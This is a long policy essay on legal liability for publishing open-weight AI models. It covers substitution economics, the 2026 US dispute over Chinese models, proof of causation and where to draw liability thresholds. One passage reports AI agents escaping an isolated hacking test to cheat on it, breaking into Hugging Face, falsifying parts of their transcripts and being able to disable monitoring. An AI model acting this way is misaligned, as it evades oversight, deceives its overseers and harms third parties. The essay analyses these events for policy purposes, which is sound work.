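| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since July. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor. Maier is right that 81 percent is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

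The cut in hacking ability looks more useful when judged by marginal risk. The unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the other open model in Moonshot's comparison, but the released version is worse. So an attacker who already had V4.1-Flash gained little from Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least judging by this one test, which Moonshot designed and ran.

Filtering probably works better for pathogens than for hacking, because facts about pathogens are in a limited set of documents that a filter can find, while hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. The two experiments also differ in method. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, starting from what seems to be the same base model as Kimi K3, so the model may already have learned much of what the company was trying to leave out. Moonshot also tested the model as released, before any attacker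 had trained it further.

The case for liability is stronger if removal can be made to work, because the threat of a lawsuit could then lead to a safer release instead of no release. Nobody has shown that removal works for a model as large as Moonshot's.

### How much substitution makes the release worthwhile

Suppose that a share *s* of the hazardous model's danger, and the same share of its external benefit, would exist even if its developer kept it private, because other models would supply them. Publishing then adds only (1 − *s*) of each. The developer still gains its full $200 million, so society gains from the release if

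*v* + (1 − *s*) × *e* > (1 − *s*) × *h*

which is the same as *v* > (1 − *s*) × (*h* − *e*). With the figures for the hazardous model, $200 million must exceed (1 − *s*) × $1.5 billion. That happens when 1 − *s* is below 0.133, so *s* has to be above about 87 percent.

| Share that would exist anyway (*s*) | External benefit added | Expected harm added | Society's net result from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
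| 0% | $500 million | $2 billion | loses $1.3 billion |
| 50% | $250 million | $1 billion | loses $550 million |
| 80% | $100 million | $400 million | loses $100 million |
| 90% | $50 million | $200 million | gains $50 million |
| 100% | nothing | nothing | gains $200 million |

Similar models can justify a release only if they already supply nearly all of the danger. A rival's probable release of an equivalent isn't enough. If there is an 80 percent chance of a perfect substitute and a 20 percent chance of none, *s*, the share of the danger that other models supply, is 80 percent on average, and the expected loss to society is $100 million. The possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, so someone who is unsure about *s* should lean toward withholding the model.

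The 87 percent threshold is probably too low, because it rests on the assumption that close rivals don't reduce the developer's gain. If competition halved the gain to $100 million, *s* would have to exceed 93 percent. Some of the gain might also be business taken from those rivals, which isn't a gain to society.

Other models may also supply different shares of the benefit and the danger. Closed models may replace most of the benefit to honest users but less of the danger, since criminals have more reason to avoid being watched. If other models would supply 95 percent of the benefit and 85 percent of the danger, publishing would add $25 million of benefit to others and $300 million of harm, and society would lose $75 million on net. If both shares were 90 percent, society would gain $50 million.

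Estimating *s* requires knowing which attacks each model makes possible and how many people would attempt them, which test scores don't measure. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test where GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent, but this doesn't show that three quarters of the danger existed before Kimi K3 was released.

Substitution also creates a problem for strict liability, because the developer pays for the harm people do with its model, which can be much more than the harm the model adds. Suppose *s* is 90 percent, but every attacker switches to the new model because it is slightly better than the alternatives. The release adds $200 million of expected harm, but a developer that can pay expects to owe $2 billion in damages. It therefore keeps the weights private, and society misses a net gain of $50 million. This is collateral chilling, though the loss is small compared with the $1.3 billion at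 stake when there is no substitute.

### Many small steps

Developers who judge each release only against earlier ones can approve a series of releases that together do great harm. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem in their own method and advised developers to assess a model's absolute danger as well, in case successive open releases raise the risk across the field to a high level through small increases.

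Suppose two companies have equivalent hazardous models, and each would gain $200 million by publishing. The first release leaves society $1.3 billion worse off, after counting that company's gain. The second adds no danger, so its $200 million gain reduces the total loss to $1.1 billion. If each company expects the other to publish, both can describe their own release as harmless. The availability of similar models is therefore a good argument for the second release, but it doesn't justify the two releases together.

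Moonshot's stated policy has this weakness, because the limit it sets rises as the frontier moves. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that the company considers Kimi K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The policy is a real restraint, and few developers have published anything like it. But in about three months, Moonshot's open models went from solving a third of its hacking tasks to four fifths, and by the company's account they stayed behind the frontier the whole time.

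Liability could break this pattern only if a court can reach every company involved and doesn't excuse each one on the grounds that criminals could have used another's model.

### Who leads in open weights, and by how much

The strongest open models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the United States trailed China in open weights by about twelve weeks.

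Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average lag at about four months in September, when the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the hacking ability closed models had six or seven months earlier. O'Brien and colleagues cited lags of six to twelve months in 2025, so the gap in general ability appears to have narrowed.

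We can roughly estimate *s* from these lags. Suppose an American company is considering publishing its closed model, which is one of the world's best and as dangerous as the hazardous one. Suppose also that the model's danger and benefit would be spread evenly over two years, by which time defenses would have caught up. If a Chinese developer will publish an equivalent after some delay, withholding the American model removes only the danger and benefit from the period of the delay. The break-even delay is 13.3 percent of two years, or a little over three months.

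| Delay before an equivalent appears abroad | *s* | Society's net result from publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Raschka's general measure) | 87% | gains about $9 million |
| 6 months (the low end of Barry's hacking measure) | 75% | loses $175 million |
| 7 months (the high end) | 71% | loses about $240 million |

The two-year figure is invented, and a longer period would favor publishing. But on these assumptions, different published estimates lead to different answers, so it matters a great deal which ability makes the model dangerous. A general index is a poor guide to how soon somebody abroad will match a particular skill, such as designing pathogens or breaking into networks.

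An American release would probably also shorten the delay before foreign developers catch up, because they learn from other companies' models, partly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). We therefore can't infer from the current lag exactly how long they would take if the best American models became harder to learn from.

The estimate is easier for an American company whose open model is weaker than Moonshot's. A foreign substitute already exists, so *s* is close to 100 percent for most purposes, and a rule that stopped the release would prevent almost no harm.

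### The American dispute of July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 on July 16 made this question political. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, officials had considered several milder measures. One was to add Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a license. Another was an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about slowing innovation had blocked all of these plans. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

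Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that a ban on downloadable model files would be nearly impossible to enforce.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

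The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outsiders examining a model will find its faults. They asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The concern about innovation moving overseas is the substitution argument, and it applies to liability as much as to a ban. They did not discuss liability, but they preferred "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", a description that fairly well fits a rule under which developers pay only after someone is hurt.

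Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Instead, it backed tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

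He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access favors defenders. He feared that in biology it favors attackers, who might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while a defense would take years to develop. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought it might, because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

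Like most of the letter's signatories, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells closed models that compete with open ones. It had also used the substitution argument itself. According to The Next Web, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June after a US export-control order, and objected that other companies' models already offered the ability that worried the government. The argument may have been right on both occasions, but it has to be judged each time by what the alternatives can do.

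The ban did not happen. In August the White House finished a voluntary scheme under which companies can submit closed models for review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme leaves out open models and that policy on Chinese ones remained unsettled. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes letting any model, including Chinese ones, into the American market once it passes tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Foreign companies that want American customers would then have a reason to comply, but people could still download the model files elsewhere.

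### Moving the release abroad or buying time

Critics of liability can argue that a domestic rule would only change the nationality of the developers whose models criminals use. American companies would stop publishing models, Chinese companies would continue, and American criminals would download the Chinese ones. Victims could no longer sue a company with assets in the United States, and American researchers and businesses would depend more on models whose developers answer to another government.

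This conclusion is sound for releases that are no more dangerous than what foreign developers have already published. Liability would do more good if it mostly did not apply to those releases. The conclusion is much weaker for an American release that is well ahead of every open model, because nobody abroad has published a substitute yet. Keeping the weights private delays the danger until someone does.

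A delay can be valuable because companies can use it to repair the flaws that a new model finds, and governments can use it to prepare for an epidemic. In the example above, a six-month delay prevented $500 million of expected harm, a quarter of the total. Yet the benefit is temporary, and its size depends on whether people use the time to prepare. If nobody repairs anything, the delay postpones the harm and may prevent very little of it.

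Foreign developers may also hold back without any threat from American courts, as Moonshot did when it curbed its new Kimi model's hacking ability. The week before, China had proposed export controls that would ban foreign sales of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. If Chinese companies or officials decline to publish the most dangerous models, *s* falls and deterrence at home prevents more harm. If an American company published such a model, Chinese companies and officials would find it harder to justify holding back.

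Domestic liability can also reach people who use foreign models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Few people own a computer that can run it, so many will send their requests to a company that hosts it. A host in the United States has assets and can be sued. Like the developer of a closed model, it can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer. If hosts had to pay for attacks they could reasonably have stopped, they would have a reason to take these steps whatever country the weights came from. The executive order that officials dropped was narrower than such a rule, since it covered security breaches and not every harm that a host's customers might do to strangers.

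Liability for business users would work similarly. A company that puts a Chinese model in charge of its accounts or machinery can be made to pay when the model hurts someone, so it will choose and supervise the model more carefully. But Amodei's objection to the ban also applies here. The worst expected harms come from criminals rather than from accidents at legitimate businesses, and criminals can rent computers abroad or run smaller models on their own machines.

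The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which exempts users and downstream firms, would do little about foreign models. A legislature worried about those models would need to add duties for hosts, limited to misuse the host can see.

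## Proving that a released model caused the harm

A company that hosts a model can give a court its records of what each customer asked the model to do. A developer that publishes weights has no such records, because the model runs on other people's machines. Liability deters a developer only if the developer expects injured people to win their lawsuits, and they may lose because nobody can tell which model a criminal used.

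Suppose a criminal downloads a model, strips out its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The criminal has no money, so the hospital sues the developer. It has to show that:

- the criminal used this developer's model,
- the break-in would not have happened without it,
- the developer owed the hospital a duty of care even though the criminal chose to commit the crime, and
- in a negligence case, the careless part of the developer's conduct made the difference.

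A strict liability statute can remove the need to prove duty and carelessness, but the hospital would still have to prove that the criminal used the model and that the model contributed to the harm.

### Which model the criminal used

In July 2026 an attacker broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It could reconstruct the order of events, but it did not know which AI model had carried out the attack, or even whether it was a jailbroken model on some company's servers or an open-weight one. (Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for this analysis, because the safeguards on hosted models blocked requests that contained real attack commands.)

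OpenAI identified its own AI agents as the attackers. They had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and were looking for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on July 19, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced the link on July 21. It later gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), puts the number of agents that joined the attack at roughly 700. Even in these records, agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

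California sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, and seeks court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged violations.

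Someone harmed through the use of a published model would have a much harder case to prove. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and no third-party criminal was involved. If a criminal had instead run a published model on a private machine, Hugging Face would have had the same 17,000 records, but no developer would have had transcripts to compare with them. Investigators would have had to find and seize the machine. A biological attack could be even harder to trace to a model, because a pathogen carries no record of the model that helped someone make it.

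Developers could try to mark their models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop, recommends releasing models with digital signatures or "fingerprints". It also discusses watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output. At that time nobody had a robust watermark for text, and a user of an open model could run it without one. Even a good fingerprint in the weights is useful only to someone who has a copy of the model. It can help show that a copy on a seized computer descends from a particular model, but a hospital that has suffered a break-in usually has only the attacker's commands.

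### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Even if the hospital identifies the model, the developer can reply that the criminal would otherwise have used another one. Civil courts generally decide such questions by what is more likely than not, a test that works badly when similar models exist.

Suppose the expected harm from criminals using the hazardous model is $2 billion, but there is an 80 percent chance that they could have done the same damage without it. Publishing the model then adds $400 million of expected harm. The developer would pay nothing if a court applied the test literally, because the court would find that the disaster would probably have happened anyway, but would be charged for the full $2 billion if the court ignored the other models. If the court instead awarded victims 20 percent of their losses, the developer would expect to pay $400 million, which equals the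 harm it added. Some courts award damages in proportion to probability when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's chance of recovery, but they seldom do so in other cases.

### The criminal's own decision

Judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty before a jury considers whether it was careless, and they are wary of claims against businesses whose ordinary conduct gives others a chance to misbehave. The *Restatement* gives the example of an eye-catching roadside advertisement whose owner can foresee that it will distract some drivers. Even so, a judge should consider whether such claims make sense before sending one to a jury.

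Ramakrishnan describes a case closer to open weights, in which a developer gives a model's weights to a university. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He would hold the university responsible, not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Courts have taken a similar view of companies whose components are not defective but are built into defective products by other manufacturers.

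The hazardous model is different because its developer has strong reason to expect someone to misuse it. Ramakrishnan leaves open how much of the resulting harm the developer should pay for.

ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports on a suit alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT aided mass shooters. A ruling could soon help show how far a developer is liable for its users' crimes, although OpenAI has more control over ChatGPT than a developer has over published weights. Congress could also settle the question. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

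### Connecting the carelessness to the injury

In a negligence case, the hospital must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the developer was careless and the model caused the harm. Weil has argued that this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. If the developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have changed the model or held it back.

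Open weights give the developer another defense. If the hospital complains about poor safeguards, the developer can say that better ones would have made no difference, because the criminal would have removed those too. With current safeguards, this will often be true. The hospital is therefore better off arguing that publishing the weights was careless in itself. It then needs no separate proof about tests or safeguards, because the careless act is the release. But a judge is more likely to dismiss this claim for lack of a duty than to dismiss a claim about a skipped test on that ground.

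### Paying less for the riskier release

Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation can reward developers for publishing a model's weights, which is more dangerous than offering the model through their own servers. A developer that runs the model itself collects records that victims can use as evidence against it, but it has no such records if it publishes the weights.

Strict liability can favor a more harmful release if victims can trace less of its harm to the model. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that offering a model through the developer's servers would cause $40 million of expected harm, and that victims could trace 90 percent of it to the model. The developer would expect to pay $36 million in damages. Publishing the weights would cause $100 million of expected harm, because nobody could cut off criminals' access, but victims could trace only 30 percent of it, so the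 developer would expect to pay $30 million. Publishing would save the developer $6 million in damages while causing $60 million more harm. The developer would pay less by publishing as long as victims could trace less than 36 percent of the harm from the published weights.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles the problem better, because a jury can count the choice of a riskier release against the developer. The figures support him, since publishing becomes more expensive once courts are more than 1.2 times as likely to find it careless as server access. If courts found carelessness in 60 percent of the traceable cases over published weights and 20 percent of those over server access, the developer would expect to pay $18 million for publishing and about $7 million for keeping the model on its servers.

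However, a negligence rule also lowers what the developer expects to pay, because victims must both trace the harm to the model and prove that the developer was careless. A developer rich enough to pay any award would withhold the hazardous model as long as it expected to pay for more than 10 percent of the harm. If victims could trace the harm 30 percent of the time and prove carelessness in 30 percent of those cases, the developer would expect to pay for only 9 percent and would release the model.

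### Relaxing the proof

Courts have often made causation easier to prove when the usual rules would leave a whole class of victims without compensation. Ramakrishnan considers asbestos litigation the most important example in practice, and he expects courts to be similarly flexible with people injured by AI.

One of the cases he relies on is *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998). A woman died of a rare lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Her family could not easily prove that the overdose rather than the drug itself had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

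This would help the hospital a great deal with the skipped safety test, but much less with identifying the model, because everyone in *Zuchowicz* knew which drug the patient had taken.

*Haft v Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case that Ramakrishnan also cites, comes closer to the problem of missing records. A father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The court made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that publishes weights likewise gives up records that its own servers would have kept. But the court in *Haft* knew whose pool it was. If courts made every developer prove that a criminal had not used its model, none could, and makers of harmless models might have to pay for attacks they had nothing to do with.

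### Liability by market share

*Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with women who could not identify the company whose drug had injured them. Their mothers had taken the drug, DES, during pregnancy, and the daughters developed cancer or other disease years later. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula. California's highest court let a victim sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each maker had to pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the victim's mother took.

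That was reasonable for DES because every company's pills were equally dangerous, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. AI models differ far more in how dangerous they are. Suppose people have downloaded the small model nine million times and the hazardous model one million times, and an unidentified criminal uses one of them to start an outbreak that does $100 million of harm. Dividing the damages by downloads would make the small model's developer pay $90 million, although its model could not have helped the criminal. A developer that gains $5 million from publishing would not risk this, so the rule would cause collateral chilling.

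A court could calculate market shares using only models capable of the attack, but it would then need reliable tests of each one, and download counts would still be a poor measure of criminal use. Some of the most likely defendants would be Chinese companies with few assets in the United States. Dividing liability by market share would work best if a few developers within the court's reach had released nearly identical hazardous models.

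### Scaling up the damages

For injurers who often escape liability, economists have a simpler remedy. They would divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them. If victims can trace 30 percent of the harm from published weights, each successful plaintiff receives 3.3 times their loss, and the developer expects to pay the full $100 million. With server access, the multiplier is 1.1, and the developer expects to pay $40 million. Courts would have to use different multipliers for the two kinds of release. If they doubled every award, the developer would expect to pay $72 million for server access and $60 million for publishing, so publishing would still be cheaper.

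The multiplier is hard to estimate because courts see only the cases that victims could trace. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v Campbell*, the Utah court justified its large punitive award partly by arguing that the insurer's misconduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The US Supreme Court gave this argument little weight. A legislature could instead write a multiplier into a statute, as Congress did when it tripled damages in antitrust cases.

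Scaling up damages would also do harm in some cases. At 30 percent traceability, the developer of the general model expects to pay $30 million, less than its $50 million gain, so it publishes. This is the right decision because the release does more good than harm. Full scaling would raise its expected payments to $100 million and stop the release. For the hazardous model, 30 percent traceability already produces $600 million in expected damages, enough to deter a developer that could pay them. At 5 percent traceability, the developer would expect to pay $100 million and would publish, but a little more than doubling the damages would deter it. A modest multiplier for hazardous models is therefore more useful than an exact one for every model.

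### Avoiding evidence of danger

A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by not looking for danger. Ramakrishnan compares this to lawsuits over toxic substances, where a manufacturer that investigates its product may create documents that help victims prove that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Such proof can lead to punitive damages. He thinks the incentive not to look may be stronger in AI than in industries such as cars and chemicals, where regulators can demand tests or reports.

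Suppose the developer in the invented case is deciding whether to test its model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. A bad result would help victims show that the model was capable of the attacks they suffered, and the share of harm they could trace to it would rise from 30 to 50 percent. If the developer published the model unchanged, its expected payments would rise from $30 million to $50 million. The test would save it money only if it led to changes that prevented more than $40 million of the $100 million of harm. Changes that strangers can undo are unlikely to prevent that much.

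California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's own disclosures against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that the complaint refers to OpenAI's October report that its agents could disable monitoring, and to its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The case may lead other companies to disclose more, or to keep fewer records.

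Skipping tests carries legal risks under negligence. In *Raine v OpenAI*, a suit over a suicide, the plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and published the results. A company that had done no testing could not offer that defense. Under strict liability, the defense would not affect whether the company must pay, though evidence of recklessness could still increase the award.

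Outside investigators also face pressure. METR acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from inviting independent researchers after future incidents, and that this concern influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information before publication, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not brought in such evaluators might have to pay personally. These penalties would make ignorance less attractive, but they apply only after a victim has won. If victims can trace 30 percent of the harm to the model, a developer will discount the penalties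 just as it discounts the damages. A legal duty to test before release, which Ramakrishnan ultimately thinks necessary, avoids this problem because it applies even if no victim can identify the model.

### Splitting the bill

The developer is rarely the only party that could have prevented the harm. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of Drupal, the open-source software for building websites, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer controls training, testing and whether to release the model. Websites that distribute weights control what they tell people about a file's origin and which files they check. Companies that build products with the model decide what data and tools it can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. The author compares this to drunk driving, where the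 law can punish the driver and, in many states, also make a bar pay if it served someone who was visibly drunk.

This makes sense for most accidents. If a business lets a model delete records without approval, the business could have prevented the loss far more cheaply than the developer. Charging the developer for the whole loss would discourage useful releases and give the business less reason to be careful.

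How much the developer pays depends on how the law divides damages among defendants. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it, a victim may be able to sue all three. Some states let the victim collect the full amount from any company found liable, which can then seek contributions from the others. In other states, each defendant pays only its own share.

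When a criminal uses a model in an attack, the developer's share of the blame can be much smaller if the weights were published. Suppose a court assigns half the blame to the criminal, 20 percent to an anonymous person who removed the model's refusals, 10 percent to a hosting company and 20 percent to the developer. Only the hosting company and the developer can pay. If the developer had offered the model only through its own servers, it would also be the host and nobody else would have modified the model, so the developer and the criminal would each get half the blame.

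| What the developer expects to pay | Server access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| All the traceable harm | $36 million | $30 million |
| Whatever the others can't pay | $36 million | $27 million |
| Only its own share | $18 million | $6 million |

When each party pays only its own share, publishing saves the developer $12 million instead of $6 million, and the developer pays for only 6 percent of the harm its published weights cause. At that rate, it would expect to pay $120 million for the hazardous model, less than the $200 million it gains, so it would publish. If it also had to pay the shares of the criminal and the anonymous modifier, it would expect to pay $540 million and would keep the weights private, provided it had the money.

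A developer gives up control of its model by choosing to publish it. If courts consider only who had control when the crime occurred, that choice will reduce the developer's liability. The essay's author, who strongly supports open weights, recognizes that for a model that made catastrophe much easier, the release could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". On that reading, his principle supports heavy liability for the developer of the hazardous model and light liability for developers of ordinary ones.

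Hosting companies could also make the harm easier to trace by keeping usage records. In the invented case, victims can trace 30 percent of the harm. If the developer pays for all the harm they trace, publishing stops being cheaper once they can trace 36 percent. Usage records might close that gap for models too large to run at home. If the developer pays only its own share, publishing remains cheaper even if victims can trace 89 percent of the harm.

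## Where to draw the line between dangerous and ordinary releases

Even if every victim could identify the model and every developer could pay, someone would still have to decide which releases should face heavy liability. If every developer could pay and were strictly liable, developers would keep both the general model and the hazardous one private, while with no liability they would publish both. Most proposals therefore draw a line, and the reply to the chilling objection depends on lawmakers being able to put it in roughly the right place.

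### Counting both mistakes

Suppose developers are considering 100 open-weight releases. Two are like the hazardous model, and each would leave society $1.3 billion worse off. The other 98 are like the general model, and each would leave society $350 million better off. A rule can go wrong by letting a hazardous release through or by stopping a general one.

A rule that stops 90 percent of the hazardous releases saves an average of 0.9 × 2 × $1.3 billion, or $2.34 billion. The 98 general releases are worth $34.3 billion. The rule therefore does more good than harm only if it wrongly stops less than about 6.8 percent of them (2.34 / 34.3), or at most six releases. This limit depends heavily on how common hazardous releases are.

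| Hazardous releases out of 100 | Share of general releases the rule can wrongly stop before it does net harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 17.6% |
| 10 | 37.1% |
| 20 | 83.6% |

In every row, stopping one hazardous release is worth as much as allowing about 3.7 general ones. For a rule to benefit society, slightly more than one in five of the releases it stops must therefore be hazardous, which is hard to achieve when hazardous releases are rare. A test that classified 90 percent of each type correctly would stop an average of 1.8 hazardous releases and 9.8 general ones, leaving society about $1.1 billion worse off than with no rule.

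The limit also depends on other assumptions. Someone who considers a trillion-dollar catastrophe three times as bad as its dollar cost, perhaps because nobody could recover from it, would accept wrongly stopping up to 28 percent of the general releases. If other models would supply half of the hazardous model's danger and benefit anyway, the limit falls to 2.9 percent. If they would instead supply half of the general model's danger and benefit, it rises to 12 percent. Anyone who calls a liability rule well calibrated is relying on estimates of all these things and should state those estimates.

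### Training cost

SB 1047, the California bill that provoked the objections of 2024, drew the line mainly by the size of the training run. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned versions of a covered model unless someone else spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning, in which case that person took over responsibility. This mattered a great deal for open weights, because a criminal can remove a model's refusals for far less than $10 million, and the developer would have been responsible for the result.

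The bill required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from biological and similar weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or other comparably grave harm. Developers could not release a model that posed such a risk, so the bill covered both preparing a model and deciding to publish it. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first offense. A penalty of at most $10 million on a $100 million training run would not by itself deter a developer that expected to gain $200 million.

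The $500 million threshold does not separate the general model from the hazardous one. The cyberattack that the general model might enable would do $2 billion of damage, so it would count as a critical harm if it hit critical infrastructure. A threshold based on the size of a harm does not account for the harm's likelihood or the release's benefits. Only the word "unreasonable" in SB 1047 could have distinguished the two models.

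Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Cost is an imperfect guide to danger, as he argued, but it has some use. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that much larger models are often more capable. It found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times the size of others. A cost threshold at least avoids treating those models alike.

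A cost threshold works best as a filter for choosing which models need a closer look. Suppose both hazardous models and half of the general ones cost more than $100 million to train, and the test that is right 90 percent of the time applies only to those models.

| Rule for the 100 releases | Hazardous releases stopped | General releases stopped | Net result compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
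| Strict liability for every release | 2 | 98 | loses $31.7 billion |
| Test for every release | 1.8 | 9.8 | loses $1.1 billion |
| Test only above the cost line | 1.8 | 4.9 | gains $0.6 billion |
| The same, with one hazardous model below the line | 0.9 | 4.9 | loses $0.5 billion |

The filter halves the number of general releases stopped by mistake, which makes the same imperfect test worth using. In the last row, one of the hazardous models is cheap, as Newsom feared, and the benefit disappears.

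### Dangerous abilities

A line based on what a model can do better fits the purpose of liability, which is to deter dangerous releases. But Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can say clearly which models are "abnormally dangerous". Blasting, the usual example, has one obvious danger, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Its ability to find flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

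American courts faced a similar problem with guns, and most refused to treat selling them as abnormally dangerous. In *Kelley v R.G. Industries* (1985), a case in which a robber had shot a grocery store worker, Maryland's highest court agreed that selling handguns in general was not abnormally dangerous. But it made manufacturers and sellers strictly liable for "Saturday Night Specials", cheap, easily hidden and badly made pistols that it considered useful mainly for crime. A judge or jury had to decide which guns qualified by considering such things as barrel length, price, materials and accuracy.

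Courts elsewhere did not adopt the idea, and in 1988 Maryland's legislature overturned the ruling. It instead set up a board to list the handguns that shops could sell. Congress went further in 2005 and protected gun makers and sellers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse.

*Kelley* shows that a court can single out a dangerous class of product without condemning all the others. But its test would not work for the hazardous model, because most people who downloaded it would use it for something harmless. A useful definition would have to name particular abilities. One example that testers can use is the High standard for biology that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

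Errors also tend to do less damage when the line follows danger closely. The calculation above treats every mistake about a general model as costing $350 million, but a test that measures danger will mostly go wrong on releases whose harm and benefit are nearly equal, where mistakes do little damage. A tester who knew the models' benefits would have to overestimate the general model's expected harm by a factor of more than 4.5 to stop it by mistake, or underestimate the hazardous model's by a factor of almost three to let it through. Mistakes can do much more damage when the line is based on cost, because a cheap model can be extremely dangerous.

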